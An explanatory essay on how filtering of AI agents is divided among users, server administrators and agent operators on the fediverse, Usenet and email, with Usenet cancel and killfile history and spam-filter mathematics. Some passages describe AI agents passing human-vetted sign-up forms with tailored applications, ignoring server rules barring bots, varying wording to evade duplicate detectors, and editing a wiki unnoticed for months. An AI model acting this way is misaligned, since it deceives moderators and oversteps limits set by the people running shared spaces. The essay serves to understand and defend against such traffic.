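# User-side versus platform-side oversight of AI agents in decentralized networks

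## Where filtering can happen in a decentralized network

A decentralized network is a communication network in which many independent parties run the servers, or take part directly, using a common protocol (a published set of technical rules for exchanging messages). Examples include email, Usenet (a system of discussion groups that dates from 1980), and the fediverse (a collection of social media servers, many of which run the free program Mastodon). *Online Safety and the "Great Decentralization"* (Lai and Roth, 2024) puts the number of fediverse servers at more than 20,000. Email and the fediverse are also federated, meaning that users have accounts on servers and the servers exchange messages.

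No single owner can decide what everyone on a decentralized network sees, so several parties share the filtering. *Decentralised content moderation* (Friedl and Morgan, 2024) describes this as spreading the authority and responsibility to moderate over many actors, and stresses that it is always a matter of degree.

The division of work developed around human senders and fairly simple spam programs, and AI agents put new strain on it. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions online, such as opening accounts or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the company that hosts it or the person who started it, and these may be different parties. User-side oversight is filtering or blocking that a recipient chooses and that affects only them. Platform-side oversight is filtering, blocking or removal by whoever runs a server or service, and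 it affects all its users. Operator-side oversight is limits that the operator sets before the agent acts on anyone else's server.

### Four places to stop a message

Suppose an agent tries to advertise a product to a woman on a small Mastodon server. A language model writes the message on computers that the agent's operator owns or rents. To get an account for sending it, the agent fills in another server's sign-up form and waits for approval if the administrator there requires it. The agent then posts the message, mentioning the woman by her address. The sender's server stores the post and forwards a copy to her server, whose software checks the sender against the administrator's list of blocked accounts and servers. If there is no match, the copy arrives in her notifications, where her own mutes and blocks apply. The message can be stopped at the operator, at either server, through a shared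 list (a list of blocked or labelled accounts, messages or servers that one party makes and others choose to adopt), or on the reader's screen.

An agent's operator can see more of what the agent does than anyone else can, but it sees little of how the agent affects other people. It can keep the agent's instructions and a log of what the agent did on every site, and a hosting company can do this for all its agents at once. *The User-Generated Agent Network*, the home page of the agent-hosting company iLands, reported 77,508 active agents for October 23, 2026, and 5,210 that had acted at least once through an outside social media account. No server administrator could have assembled those figures. But an operator may not check its records. OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on a volunteer-run German wiki in 2026, and nobody noticed until late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI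 agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Operators also have a weak incentive to limit their agents, because overly strict limits block their own customers' legitimate work, while the harm from loose limits falls mostly on strangers.

The administrator of the sender's server sees the network address, email address and written application from the sign-up, along with technical traces of the software that submitted the form. The administrator of the woman's server sees only the incoming posts and whatever users report. Lai and Roth point out that administrators can consult only their own server's logs, which makes a campaign across many servers hard to detect, and that they often have to remove material by hand, post by post. A mistake at sign-up shuts out one real person, while a mistaken defederation, one server's refusal to exchange messages with another, cuts off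 everybody on both servers from each other. The administrators, many of them volunteers, put in the time and cover the hosting bills.

Whoever maintains a shared list can gather reports from several servers and notice patterns that no single server would reveal. Every server that adopts the list benefits when the maintainer reviews cases carefully. But if the maintainer is careless and lists someone wrongly, that person loses readers on servers whose administrators never examined the case. The maintainer does the inspection, while adopters only have to check the list and can easily skip even that. On Bluesky, labelers offer something similar to individual readers by attaching labels to accounts or posts, which each user can choose to act on.

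The reader sees only the finished message, but she knows whether she wanted it. Usenet readers filtered unwanted messages with killfiles, personal lists of authors and subjects for their software to skip. If a reader blocks the wrong sender, the mistake affects only the two of them. But she has to keep spending attention on filtering. In September 2026, the newsletter writer Ernie Smith (2026) reported that at least six iLands agents had contacted him within two days, so blocking one would have left at least five others.

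### Hiding, refusing and correcting

People use "blocking" for actions that have different results. Hiding removes a message only from one person's view. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled people's experience with hate speech and personal filters, notes that other users can still see what one user's filter hides. This hardly matters for an advertisement, but if the message is a false accusation against the reader, hiding it keeps her from knowing what others are reading about her.

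When a server refuses an account or another server, it blocks it for all of its own users. A refused agent can still apply to another server, and a refused server can stay online for anyone who still accepts it. In November 2026 the FBI seized the domain of a Mastodon server that carried explicit and potentially illegal content. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports fediverse moderators, said in its *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) that the rest of the network had already responded to that domain. Other administrators could protect their own users from the server but could not take its domain offline.

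Correcting an agent changes what it does next on every site it visits. Only the operator can do this dependably, by rewriting the agent's instructions, withdrawing a permission or switching it off. An administrator can publish a rule but can't ensure that agents follow it. In September 2026 an agent named Arkady signed up at the server Toot Wales and then read its bot policy, as the administrator jaz (2026) reported. The agent found that it could not meet the terms, which included naming a human owner, and asked for its account to be deleted. That same day stux (2026), the administrator of mstdn.social, complained that agents were ignoring the rule that barred them. Some agents evidently follow written rules, but an administrator can't tell in advance which ones will.

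### What filtering costs

A simple product gives the labour that a flow of unwanted messages or accounts creates:

*total labour = parties who inspect × unwanted items each sees × time per item*

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 500 servers each receive 60 sign-ups a day from agents, and that an administrator needs one minute to judge each sign-up. Each server's administrator then spends an hour a day on this, and together they spend 500 hours, the work of more than sixty people on eight-hour shifts. If one operator runs all those agents, it can set a single limit on new accounts, and its effort does not grow with the number of servers.

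Sixty items a day is a realistic load. During a wave of bulk registrations in September 2026, one administrator rejected dozens of accounts by hand and then wrote a filtering rule that blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours, according to IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026). While such a rule works, the time per item is close to zero. But the attack changed several times within days and quickly got past each countermeasure, so some of the time saved went into writing new rules. The number of items can also jump. Michael Szell (2026), of the server datasci.social, reported that attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000 percent in a few weeks, which means more than eleven times the work if the time per item stays constant. It probably won't stay constant. According to *Federating Governance* (2026), a study of rules on Mastodon servers, growing communities bring moderators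 more varied users and problems, and federation adds the norms of other servers.

A shared list reduces the number of parties who inspect each account or text, provided that the same one turns up in more than one place. Leaving all the filtering to readers increases that number. If the 500 administrators in the example admitted all 30,000 accounts, and each account reached 100 readers who took two seconds to dismiss it, the readers would spend a total of about 1,670 hours a day on this.

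Each operator has to set the limit at the source separately, so this option saves less work than it first appears to. A company with tens of thousands of agents can set one limit for all of them, but ten thousand people with an agent each would have to set ten thousand, and a determined spammer will set none. How much a single measure achieves depends on how concentrated the activity is. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts posted 32 percent of all comments on Moltbook, a social site for agents only, and that their share fell to 0.5 percent after one intervention by the platform. Moltbook's owner could act for the whole site, but nobody can do that for the fediverse.

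### How agents differ from older spam software

Older spam programs mostly sent copies of the same message, so filters looked for repetition. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detectors search for accounts whose activity is too alike to be independent. Agents can vary their wording, slang and posting times enough to escape that test. But they don't always do this. *When Agents Talk* (2026) recorded 4,999 posts on Moltbook in a single minute, all carrying the same slogan, which a duplicate filter would still catch.

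Agents also complete sign-up forms that used to stop spam. *The Future of Forums Is Lies, I Guess*, by Kyle Kingsbury (aphyr), describes a case on a Mastodon server he helps to run for about six hundred people. He asks applicants to write a sentence or two about their connection to the community, and in almost six years only a handful of spam accounts got through. In 2025 he approved a plausible application, and within hours the account was advertising market research. Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, with text tailored to each one. He strongly suspected a language model but could not prove it. He worried more that moderators could no longer reliably refuse such applications without also turning away people looking for company, a loss that the labour formula does not include.

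Unlike spam programs, some agents hold back of their own accord. One wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier that it had read sign-up forms without applying, because a made-up answer was "the exact behaviour the question exists to catch" (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*).

Rejecting an agent may leave the administrator with an appeal to read, which rejecting a spam program did not. In 2025 aphyr wrote that he would not be surprised to see spambots contest moderation decisions by email. In September 2026 jaz described an agent that appealed its suspension, going through the prohibited activities to argue that it had done none of them, and also emailed the help line.

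Finally, many agents can do the same thing without a common instruction, as the six agents that wrote to Smith may have done. In a botnet, by contrast, every machine carries out one controller's orders, so whoever finds the controller can stop the rest. In a statement that Smith reproduced, the iLands founder Kaixin Tang explained that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, which pay for their computing at roughly 1,000 to the dollar, and then "earn their own living". More than 27,000 agents had that same reason to look for customers. *Flag Game* (2026), a study of agent groups in a simplified setting, makes the general point that such groups can behave in ways that none of their members were designed to.

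*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes people who use AI to manage many accounts from agents that coordinate among themselves, and concludes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Even agents that share no instruction may share a host, so a single limit at iLands could apply to all the agents it hosts.

### The argument for moving control to users

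Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, argued in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019) that filtering should move to the ends of the network. He reasoned that because people disagree about what counts as abuse, a company that judges hundreds of millions of posts a day will inevitably remove things that many want kept and keep things that many want removed, however many moderators it hires. He proposed open protocols with competing filters on top. Most people would pick a filter from an organization they trusted and adjust it, rather than write their own rules. Speakers whom the popular filters left out could still post, but would reach fewer people. Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey cited the essay when he announced the Bluesky project that December, as Masnick (2019) recounted in the magazine *Reason*.

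The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford made a similar proposal in 2020 out of concern about platforms' power. They proposed independent services, which they called middleware, that would sit between a large platform and its users and would select and label what each user sees. Fukuyama argued in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal: Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online* that private corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what information to amplify or suppress.

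The standard reply is that some harms fall on people who had no say in the choice of filter. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) supports user-chosen filters but acknowledges that moderation also affects bystanders, and it lists harassment and weaker moderation of illegal content among the risks. On illegal content, Masnick had argued in his essay that criminal communities already exist, that law enforcement mostly deals with them, and that open protocols would change little. That may be an adequate answer for crimes the police pursue, but it does not help a server that has stopped working. In September 2026 the admin of the Italian server mastodon.uno reported that an attack by AI bots had taken another server, poliverso.org, offline several times in a few days (mastodon admin, 2026). Readers' filters could not have kept it running, though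 the admin said some better-equipped servers had coped.

In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Fukuyama conceded that filtering out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement is complex and costly and must remain with the well-resourced platforms, with middleware on top. Daphne Keller's companion essay, *Making Middleware Work* (2021), asked who would bear the "enormous costs" of curation. Masnick had said his plan would appeal to large platforms because it would relieve them of the expense of moderation, but someone else then has to pay for it. On the fediverse, there is often no well-resourced platform underneath to do the costly filtering, so it falls to an administrator like aphyr, who has six hundred users and only some free time.

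Lai and Roth would let communities keep control of contested matters, such as political speech and adult material, while sharing tools and funding for problems on which nearly everyone agrees, such as spam and child sexual abuse material. Schroeder and colleagues also see a place for user choice, through optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. But they put continuous detection by platforms first, and warn that swarms could manipulate the shields' shared feedback.

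Agent traffic falls on both sides of Lai and Roth's line because some recipients want it. By iLands' account, an agent named Pip emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to look for work and got a paid commission, which a server-wide ban on mail from agents would have prevented. Masnick's case for individual choice is strong for messages like that, but much weaker for bulk sign-ups, where administrators have done most of the work before any reader has a message to judge.

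## Usenet: killfiles, cancel messages and the 1998 moratorium

Usenet readers could filter messages for themselves long before Masnick recommended it, but their filters did not reduce the spam that servers had to carry. By the mid-1990s a small group of volunteers was deleting spam from thousands of other people's servers. In April 1998 about forty of them stopped for two weeks, hoping to make internet providers do the work themselves.

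### How articles spread

A Usenet message, or article, is posted to one or more newsgroups, each with its own topic. Newsgroups whose names start the same way form a hierarchy, such as comp.* for computing or de.* for German-language groups. The author's server passes the article to a few neighbouring servers, which pass it to their own neighbours, until most servers that carry the group have a copy.

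JoeBuck (2011), in *Moglen on Freedom Box and making a free net*, described how two servers avoid sending each other the same article twice. Every article has a unique message ID and a path listing the servers it has passed through. When two servers connect, each offers the other its articles by message ID, leaving out any whose path contains the other server's name.

The path also gives administrators a simple way to refuse articles, which they call aliasing out a site. An administrator can have a neighbouring server treat "badsite" as another name for her server. The neighbour then won't send her any article with "badsite" in its path, as if her server had already received it.

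Every server holds its own copy of an article, so nobody can delete it from the whole network. In *Cancel Messages*, a guide for ordinary users, Skirvin (1999) explains that each site decides how long to keep articles (from a day to several weeks), which sites to accept them from and which deletion requests to honour. But a server that deletes an article soon after receiving it also stops offering it to its neighbours, which can keep it from reaching other sites that took no part in the deletion.

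### Killfiles and moderated groups

A reader's killfile can list people, whole sites or words in the subject line. Some programs instead offer scoring, in which the reader assigns points to authors and keywords and the program ranks or hides each article by its total, so a favourite author can outweigh a tedious subject.

In the *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ*, Southwick (1996) pointed readers to killfiles to deal with unpleasant posters. The FAQ served newsgroups where administrators discussed abuse, and complaints about rudeness or a single advertisement were out of place there. People in those groups wanted to hear about spam, which they defined by quantity. Readers dealt with matters of taste, while volunteers dealt with bulk posting, which nearly everyone disliked. Lai and Roth would later propose a similar division.

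Killfiles work well against a tiresome regular who keeps the same name. They are much less effective when a sender changes name and subject with every post, as an AI agent easily can, because the reader has nothing stable to add to the killfile.

In a moderated newsgroup, servers email each new article to a moderator, who posts the acceptable ones with a header line marking them as approved. Anyone who knows the format can forge that line, so moderators may delete articles they never approved. Skirvin describes a moderator's authority over the group as absolute. Because moderators read for meaning, they can reject an advertisement that nobody has posted before. But they have to read every article, and an agent that wrote plausible ones would add to their work and make each decision harder, as aphyr found with sign-up forms.

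### Cancel messages

A cancel message is an ordinary article with an extra header line that contains the word "cancel" and the message ID of another article. Each server that accepts cancels deletes its copy of that article. Usenet's designers expected authors to cancel their own articles, to take back a remark or correct an error. Administrators later accepted cancels from third parties in a few situations. Skirvin lists spam, unapproved articles in moderated groups, floods of similar articles from a faulty program, binary files in text groups, and articles forged in someone else's name.

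Usenet had no way to prove who had sent a cancel. Sites ignored cancels that did not appear to come from the article's author, so the volunteers, according to Southwick, wrote their header lines to look as if the author had sent them. To make up for this, they adopted several conventions. They added a header line with an email address for complaints. They gave each cancel a message ID made of "cancel." followed by the original's ID, so that if two volunteers spotted the same spam, their cancels had the same ID and servers kept only one. They also put the name of a fictitious site, "cyberspam", in the path, so that an administrator who didn't want spam cancels could alias out cyberspam and never receive them.

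Every copy of a spam message needed its own cancel message. On 8 June 1997, Chris Lewis, the best-known volunteer, cancelled an advertisement about selling photographs and reported 503 copies from the same user that day. Volunteers used programs called cancelbots to send cancels in such numbers. In January 1996, Southwick insisted that a person deliberately released every spam cancel, and wrote that he had never heard of a bot that ran unattended. By 1999, Skirvin defined a cancelbot as a program that searches for matching messages itself, though under a human operator.

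In the labour formula, cancelling reduces the number of parties who inspect a spam message to one, and thousands of servers then act on that person's judgement, including any mistakes. Richard Depew, an early user of cancelbots, made a spelling error in his program that flooded the group news.admin.policy for several hours. Skirvin considered it worse when a misconfigured cancelbot deleted everything from the provider Netcom.

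Other people did such damage on purpose. In December 1994 someone cancelled every message in the group alt.2600 and in a group about network abuse, then flooded both with thousands of articles. Lewis did much of the cleanup, realized he now had a working cancelbot, and went on to use it against spam. In September 1996 unknown attackers sent tens of thousands of cancels, some of them under an antisemitic label in a group about Israel. Lewis reposted nearly all the lost articles. Volunteers also ran a program called Dave the Resurrector, which automatically reposted cancelled articles in the administrators' own groups.

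The obvious fix was to accept cancels only from an article's author or the administrator of the author's server. On the Cypherpunks mailing list, Michael Handler described a draft proposal to do this and noted that it would also block helpful cancellers such as Cancelmoose, an anonymous volunteer who had been cancelling spam since 1994. JoeBuck later called the cancel system completely insecure but said it was the only thing that kept Usenet alive after spammers found it. Hambridge and Lunde (1998) wrote more cautiously in *Make Enemies Fast*, a draft guide to unsolicited mail and postings, that cancelbots held the problem "somewhat in check". Several people proposed ways to authenticate cancels, but by 1999 none was in wide use.

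### Counting copies with the Breidbart Index

People who cancel other people's articles need a rule that administrators with very different opinions can accept. The volunteers decided to count copies and ignore content. They used an index that Seth Breidbart had invented, the sum, over all copies of an article, of the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy went to:

*BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ*

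Here *k* is the number of copies, *n₁* is the number of groups in which the first copy appeared, *n₂* the number for the second, and so on. Four copies, each posted to nine groups, score 4 × √9 = 12. Twenty copies, each posted to one group, score 20. Skirvin and Lewis (1998), in *Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines*, gave the threshold as a score of 20 or more within 45 days. Volunteers could therefore cancel the twenty single posts but not the four wider ones, although the four appeared in 36 groups and the twenty in at most 20.

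The square root makes the index lenient towards cross-posting, in which one article appears in several groups. A server stores a cross-posted article only once, while separate copies each take up space. Skirvin and Lewis also describe an experimental second version, BI2, which is the average of the original index and the total number of groups. The two versions give very different results for a sender who wants to reach 36 groups:

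| How the sender reaches 36 groups | BI | BI2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy to 36 groups | 6 | 21 |
| 4 copies to 9 groups each | 12 | 24 |
| 9 copies to 4 groups each | 18 | 27 |
| 36 copies to 1 group each | 36 | 36 |

Only the last sender exceeds the threshold on the original index, while all four exceed it on BI2. Cancellers kept using the original index, except in the Dutch-language groups, which used a variant of BI2. Other hierarchies set lower thresholds, and the German-language groups chose a threshold of 5 over seven days. Under the general rule, a single article could never reach the threshold, because it would have to appear in 400 groups, more than the software allowed. But once a sender had passed the threshold, cancellers could cancel every further copy unless the sender made a clear effort to stop.

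The volunteers applied the rule even to causes they sympathized with. In 1995 Lewis cancelled mass postings by Austin Bastable, a man with multiple sclerosis who was campaigning for voluntary euthanasia. Lewis said that he sympathized with Bastable's position but that "spam is spam".

Publishing a limit also lets senders know how much they can post without being cancelled. Southwick reported that Cancelmoose refused to name a number, expecting people to post one copy fewer than the limit. Southwick thought a couple of 19-copy spams would make the accepted limit fall sharply. Rahul Dhesi, another early supporter of cancelbots, preferred a limit of five copies in ten days.

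### When every message is new

Calculating the index requires deciding which articles are copies of each other. Skirvin and Lewis counted articles as "substantively identical" if they carried essentially the same message, including articles slightly adapted for each group and articles advertising the same service. In a straw poll on three newsgroups in December 1994, as many as 90 percent of respondents supported cancelling adapted copies.

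Software can easily find exact copies by reducing each text to a short fingerprint and counting repeats, but in the simplest version, changing a single word changes the fingerprint. Programs that compare phrases can also catch lightly edited copies. Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 articles from scratch and posts each one to a single group. If a canceller treats them as copies, they score 1,000 together, fifty times the threshold, but if nobody connects them, each scores 1 and they all stay up.

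A canceller could still group advertisements by product, as the definition allows, and a common link or telephone number would help, but this takes more time than matching text. Grouping political opinions is harder to justify. The canceller would have to decide that a thousand differently argued articles amount to the same message, and the rule was supposed to avoid such judgements about content.

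The rule would also fail to limit the total volume of advertising from agents that work separately. If 27,000 agents like those at iLands each offered a different service on Usenet and posted 19 single advertisements in 45 days, together they would send 513,000 articles without any agent breaking the rule.

Usenet's volunteers defeated one attack that used new text every time. An anonymous programmer known as HipCrime distributed a program called NewsAgent. Its later versions posted long, randomly generated messages, each with a header line that made servers replace an existing article with the new one. Skirvin reports that volunteers cancelled these messages almost immediately and reposted the originals. He also observes that most large attacks of forged cancels could be identified by a common header or phrase. An operator who varies only the wording of its agents' articles may leave similar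 clues in the posting address or the timing. But any reader could see that something was wrong with NewsAgent's random text, which would not be true of a well-written article by an agent.

The volunteers also agreed that anyone could cancel any version of the chain letter "Make Money Fast" on sight, without checking the threshold, which the letter had passed years before. It kept returning, and Skirvin explains that checking by hand took individuals a lot of time. The exception worked because everybody knew the letter. If an agent invented a new pitch every day, people would never have time to agree on what to recognize.

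### Objections to the cancellers

Supporters of cancelling wrote most of these guides, but they recorded the objections at some length. One objection was that deleting other people's articles is censorship. The usual reply was that a spam cancel is like stopping someone from using a megaphone in the middle of the night, since the sender could still post the same thing once. Skirvin conceded that cancelling might be censorship even when justified, and that each extension of the practice made the next one harder to resist. Goldman argued in *War of the Cancelbots* that anyone who could cancel a selection of a person's articles could distort that person's reputation, since people form opinions of others from what they post.

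Critics also complained that cancellers were accountable to nobody. Good practice required a canceller to announce each action in a public newsgroup, notify the sender and read complaints. But the most active cancelbot, Cosmo Roadkill, belonged to someone who used the name "Uncle Roadkill" and never responded to complaints. Skirvin credited this bot with cancelling most of Usenet's spam. He said its mistakes outraged people, but he could report no remedy for them.

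Some attackers used the volunteers' practice to argue that "if one may cancel, all may cancel", and sent forged cancels hoping that sites would switch off the whole cancel system. The volunteers answered that their authority came from the administrators who accepted their cancels. Each site owned its machines and could refuse the cancels, and Skirvin names America Online among the sites that honoured none.

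That is a good answer to an administrator but a weaker one to a reader or an author. A reader could not restore an article her server had deleted. Even a server that refused cancels might never receive an article if its neighbours had already deleted it.

The dispute over free.* tested whether whole groups could refuse cancellation. In July 1998 users recreated this hierarchy with the rule that nobody could cancel anything in it, not even their own articles. Some spam cancellers did not want to exempt it and were angry that its founders had told them what to do without consulting them. The founders' supporters asked how cancellers who ignored a hierarchy's wishes were any better than rogue cancellers. The guidelines that Skirvin and Lewis published that November accept that hierarchies may opt out if their users and administrators decide to. In 1999 Skirvin still listed as an open question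 whether the cancellers had to ask permission or the hierarchy had to approach them and help make the exemption work.

An exemption like this protects users who want every post, including spam, but does not help readers in free.* who want some filtering without a stranger choosing it for everyone.

### NoCeM and filters on servers

Cancelmoose designed NoCeM (pronounced "no see 'em") to give that reader a choice. Anyone could publish a list of articles that others might not want to read, signed with the encryption program PGP so that recipients could verify where it came from. Recipients decided whose lists to use and what to do with the articles on them. A reader's program could hide the articles or mark them as already read, and Skirvin notes that a contrary reader could even have it show them first. NoCeM solved the problem that Handler had found with authenticated cancels by letting volunteers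 sign in their own names and still help strangers. A signature couldn't show that the volunteer had judged correctly, but a dissatisfied reader could stop using the list.

Southwick introduced NoCeM in 1996 as a feature of the reader's own program. By the 1998 moratorium, people were discussing it mainly as a server tool that let an administrator use its lists to delete articles for everyone.

The explanation is partly technical. Only one newsreader supported NoCeM when Southwick wrote, and it ran on Unix. Three years later the software still depended on Unix programs that could work with PGP, and import and export restrictions made PGP hard to obtain in some countries. Incentives probably mattered too. A reader had to install the software and decide which strangers to trust, and this work hid unwanted articles only for that reader. An administrator could do it once for hundreds or thousands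 of people and also save disk space. Many administrators also wanted a replacement for third-party cancels, which used forged headers.

When an administrator deleted the articles on a NoCeM list, NoCeM became platform-side oversight. Users could no longer choose which lists to apply, though the administrator still could, as fediverse administrators do with shared blocklists.

NoCeM would handle newly written messages better than the Breidbart Index, because its lists identify articles by message ID and a publisher can include an article for any reason. But someone still has to find each article. If an agent writes a thousand, a volunteer has to recognize them all or trust a program to do it.

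Server filters such as Cleanfeed checked incoming articles against patterns that an administrator could edit, so they did not depend on a volunteer's judgement of each article. They could also block forged cancels that shared a feature, if the administrator kept the patterns up to date. According to Skirvin, newer server software automatically filtered articles with pictures, articles in HTML, anything a sender had posted more than a few times, and articles that went to more than about five groups. These limits were much stricter than a Breidbart score of 20. Cancellers needed a threshold that thousands of sites would tolerate, while an administrator who filtered only her own server could choose limits that suited her users. However, each site had to install and maintain its own filter.

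### The Usenet Death Penalty

Killfiles, cancels and filters all deal with spam after someone has posted it. The Usenet Death Penalty was a way to pressure the provider whose customers were posting it. In a passive death penalty, administrators alias out the offending site, so its articles no longer reach their servers. This resembles defederation, and Skirvin describes the passive form as widely accepted because each site decides only for itself. In an active death penalty, volunteers cancel every article from the site wherever it appears, including on servers whose administrators took no part in the decision.

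Under the active version, a site that had allowed abuse for weeks received warnings, and people then debated the penalty in public. If they reached a consensus, the site had another week to fix the problem before the cancels began.

Volunteers imposed an active penalty on UUNet, a large internet provider, on 1 August 1997. Tech Monitor reported that the penalty removed all messages from UUNet's users and that the publication's own test messages disappeared at once. UUNet threatened legal action, and its executives called the penalty "digital terrorism". UUNet also adopted anti-spam policies, though it said it had been planning to act anyway, and the organizers lifted the penalty on 6 August. CompuServe changed its rules within a day of receiving the same penalty that November.

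In February 1998, Netcom responded to a threat from activists by taking steps to reduce the marketing messages passing through its system, and the activists backed down, according to Internet News' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998). A Netcom vice president said the company had taken the threat very seriously because many of its 500,000 customers used Usenet.

MacKinnon (1998) sketched a protest statement for the mailing list Nettime, arguing that the penalty infringed the liberties of ordinary Netcom users and urging people to close their accounts with any provider that took part. Supporters could answer that polite complaints had failed, and that customers were the one group the penalized companies could not ignore. Skirvin judged the active penalty more effective politically than technically, and the quick changes at CompuServe and Netcom support this.

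For AI agents, the pressure could easily fall on the wrong party. UUNet controlled the spammers' accounts and could close them. An agent operator may not run a Usenet or fediverse server, and its agents may post through accounts on dozens of other people's servers. Cutting off those servers would punish their administrators and users, while the operator could have its agents sign up elsewhere.

### The moratorium of April 1998

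By early 1998 Lewis estimated that spam and the messages cancelling it made up 80 percent of Usenet traffic. On 31 March he announced that about forty volunteers would stop sending spam cancels, and the moratorium began on 3 April. In his statement, which appeared in Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*, he complained that more and more sites were turning cancels off while still relying on the cancellers to remove spam before it arrived.

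They could do both because a neighbouring server that accepted a cancel and deleted a spam article quickly never offered it to the sites further along. An administrator who refused all cancels therefore still received less spam because of them. Her logs recorded only what had arrived, so she could not see this effect and might reasonably have concluded that her site did not need the volunteers.

Lewis wanted providers to filter incoming spam and to stop their own customers from sending it. He said the group had always aimed to make itself unnecessary. Internet News expected little change on servers that used NoCeM, which suggests that the volunteers meant to keep identifying spam and to stop only the deletions on other people's servers. Internet News warned that servers without NoCeM might slow down or crash.

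Some did crash, mostly at small providers without filters, and a few newsgroups in the loosely run alt.* hierarchy may not have recovered. But the general collapse some had predicted did not happen. Cosmo Roadkill ignored the moratorium and kept cancelling. Lewis ended it after two weeks, saying it had raised awareness and pushed smaller providers and newsgroup administrators into installing filters.

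The rise in spam on a server during those two weeks would be a rough measure of how much the strikers had been keeping off it. If senders posted as much as before, a hypothetical 20 percent rise would mean that the strikers had been removing one sixth of the spam that would otherwise have reached the server, and a 400 percent rise would mean four fifths. Both could be true of different servers, since a site's increase depended on its own filters and on what its neighbours did.

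The moratorium has serious weaknesses as a natural experiment. The largest cancelbot never stopped, so nobody observed Usenet without cancels. The announcement gave administrators a few days to install filters and spammers the same few days to plan. Sites that had always refused cancels are a poor comparison group, because their neighbours' deletions had been reducing the spam they received too. Spam also varied from week to week for other reasons. The main claim that providers changed their behaviour comes from Lewis, who had organized the moratorium to bring about that change.

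The crashes are firmer evidence. They show that some small sites depended on unpaid work that their administrators had not arranged and could not quickly replace, but not how many sites did, or whether most of Usenet could have managed without the volunteers for a year.

A similar dependence could develop wherever a few people remove agents' messages before others see them, and the people who benefited would have just as little reason to notice. Usenet later dwindled, while email survived, with paid staff doing much of its filtering. Lewis moved into that work, and by 2002 he led a team of five that filtered email for a company with more than 45,000 employees.

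## Email: provider filtering and the iLands agents of 2026

Like Usenet, email began as an open system in which anyone could write to anyone at almost no cost. In the 1990s recipients mostly dealt with unwanted mail themselves, by deleting it or writing rules for their mail programs. The companies and institutions that run mail servers gradually took over this work, and they now reject or divert most spam before the recipient sees it. Their filters rely heavily on recognizing bad behavior at large scale. In September 2026 these filters had to handle mail from a company whose AI agents each sent a few polite, individually written emails.

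### Blocklists of senders

An email server usually connects directly to the recipient's server, whereas Usenet articles passed through neighbouring servers. The receiving email server learns the sending machine's network address before it accepts any text. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie began publishing a list of network addresses whose operators sent or tolerated spam, and other administrators set their servers to check it.

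A server checks such a list through the domain name system, the internet directory that turns names into numbers. To check the address 192.0.2.99, it reverses the four numbers, adds the list's own domain, and looks up the resulting name, such as 99.2.0.192.list.example. If the name exists, the address is on the list. According to Spamhaus, which publishes several of the best-known lists, the administrator can have the server reject the message or accept it and tag it for further filtering. Spamhaus says it protects 4.5 billion mailboxes, so a single listing can cut a sender off from a large part of the world's email.

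Spammers can change network addresses cheaply, so some blocklists list domains instead. Spamhaus' *Domain Blocklist (DBL)* covers domains with a poor reputation, which Spamhaus calculates from each domain's behavior. The security company Abusix uses spam traps, addresses that no real person uses, so any mail they receive is unsolicited. It extracts every domain from the trapped messages, removes those on its welcome lists, and lists the rest. It also reduces each name to the main domain so that spammers can't evade the list by switching subdomains.

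These are shared lists, but administrators adopt them. Recipients seldom know which lists their provider uses, and they never see the messages it rejects.

### Graham's filter

In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham proposed judging the text instead of the sender. He argued in his essay *A Plan for Spam* that spammers could get around any other obstacle, but they still had to deliver their message. His program started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones from his own mail, and gave each word a score between 0 and 1:

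*p = (b/B) ÷ (b/B + 2g/G)*

Here *b* and *g* are the numbers of times the word occurs in the spam and in the wanted mail, and *B* and *G* are the numbers of messages in each collection. Graham doubled the count for wanted mail because losing a real message is worse than reading an advertisement. If "guaranteed" occurs 360 times in 4,000 spam messages and 20 times in 4,000 wanted ones, its score is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9.

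For each new message, the program took the fifteen words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

*P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × …) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]*

Suppose an advertisement contains three useful words, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying the scores gives 0.288, and multiplying one minus each score gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012. The message therefore scores 0.288 ÷ (0.288 + 0.012) = 0.96. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam. The method is called Bayesian after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem describes how to update a probability with new evidence. It assumes that words occur independently of each other, which is untrue but did little harm in practice. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five spams in a thousand and discarded no wanted mail.

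He thought each user should train a filter on their own mail, because people differ in what they want to read. A mortgage broker, for example, wants to read many messages about interest rates. But few people wanted to train a filter, and a provider could learn from the mail of millions of users at once, so a tool designed for readers ended up mostly on servers, as NoCeM had on Usenet.

Spammers adapted by adding words from ordinary prose. Scientific American's *Spam*, an extract from a history of the subject, describes "litspam", cut-up literary texts reassembled to exploit weaknesses in the filters. According to the extract, Bayesian filters ended the respectable sales pitch, whose stock phrases had become easy to recognize. Graham had predicted that future spam would be a neutral sentence or two and a link, because filters would leave no room for a longer pitch. A language model makes the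 longer pitch possible again by writing it in the recipient's own vocabulary.

### Authentication and the bulk-sender rules

A spammer could forge the sender's address on an email as easily as a canceller could forge a header on Usenet. Email providers gradually adopted three standards that make forgery harder:

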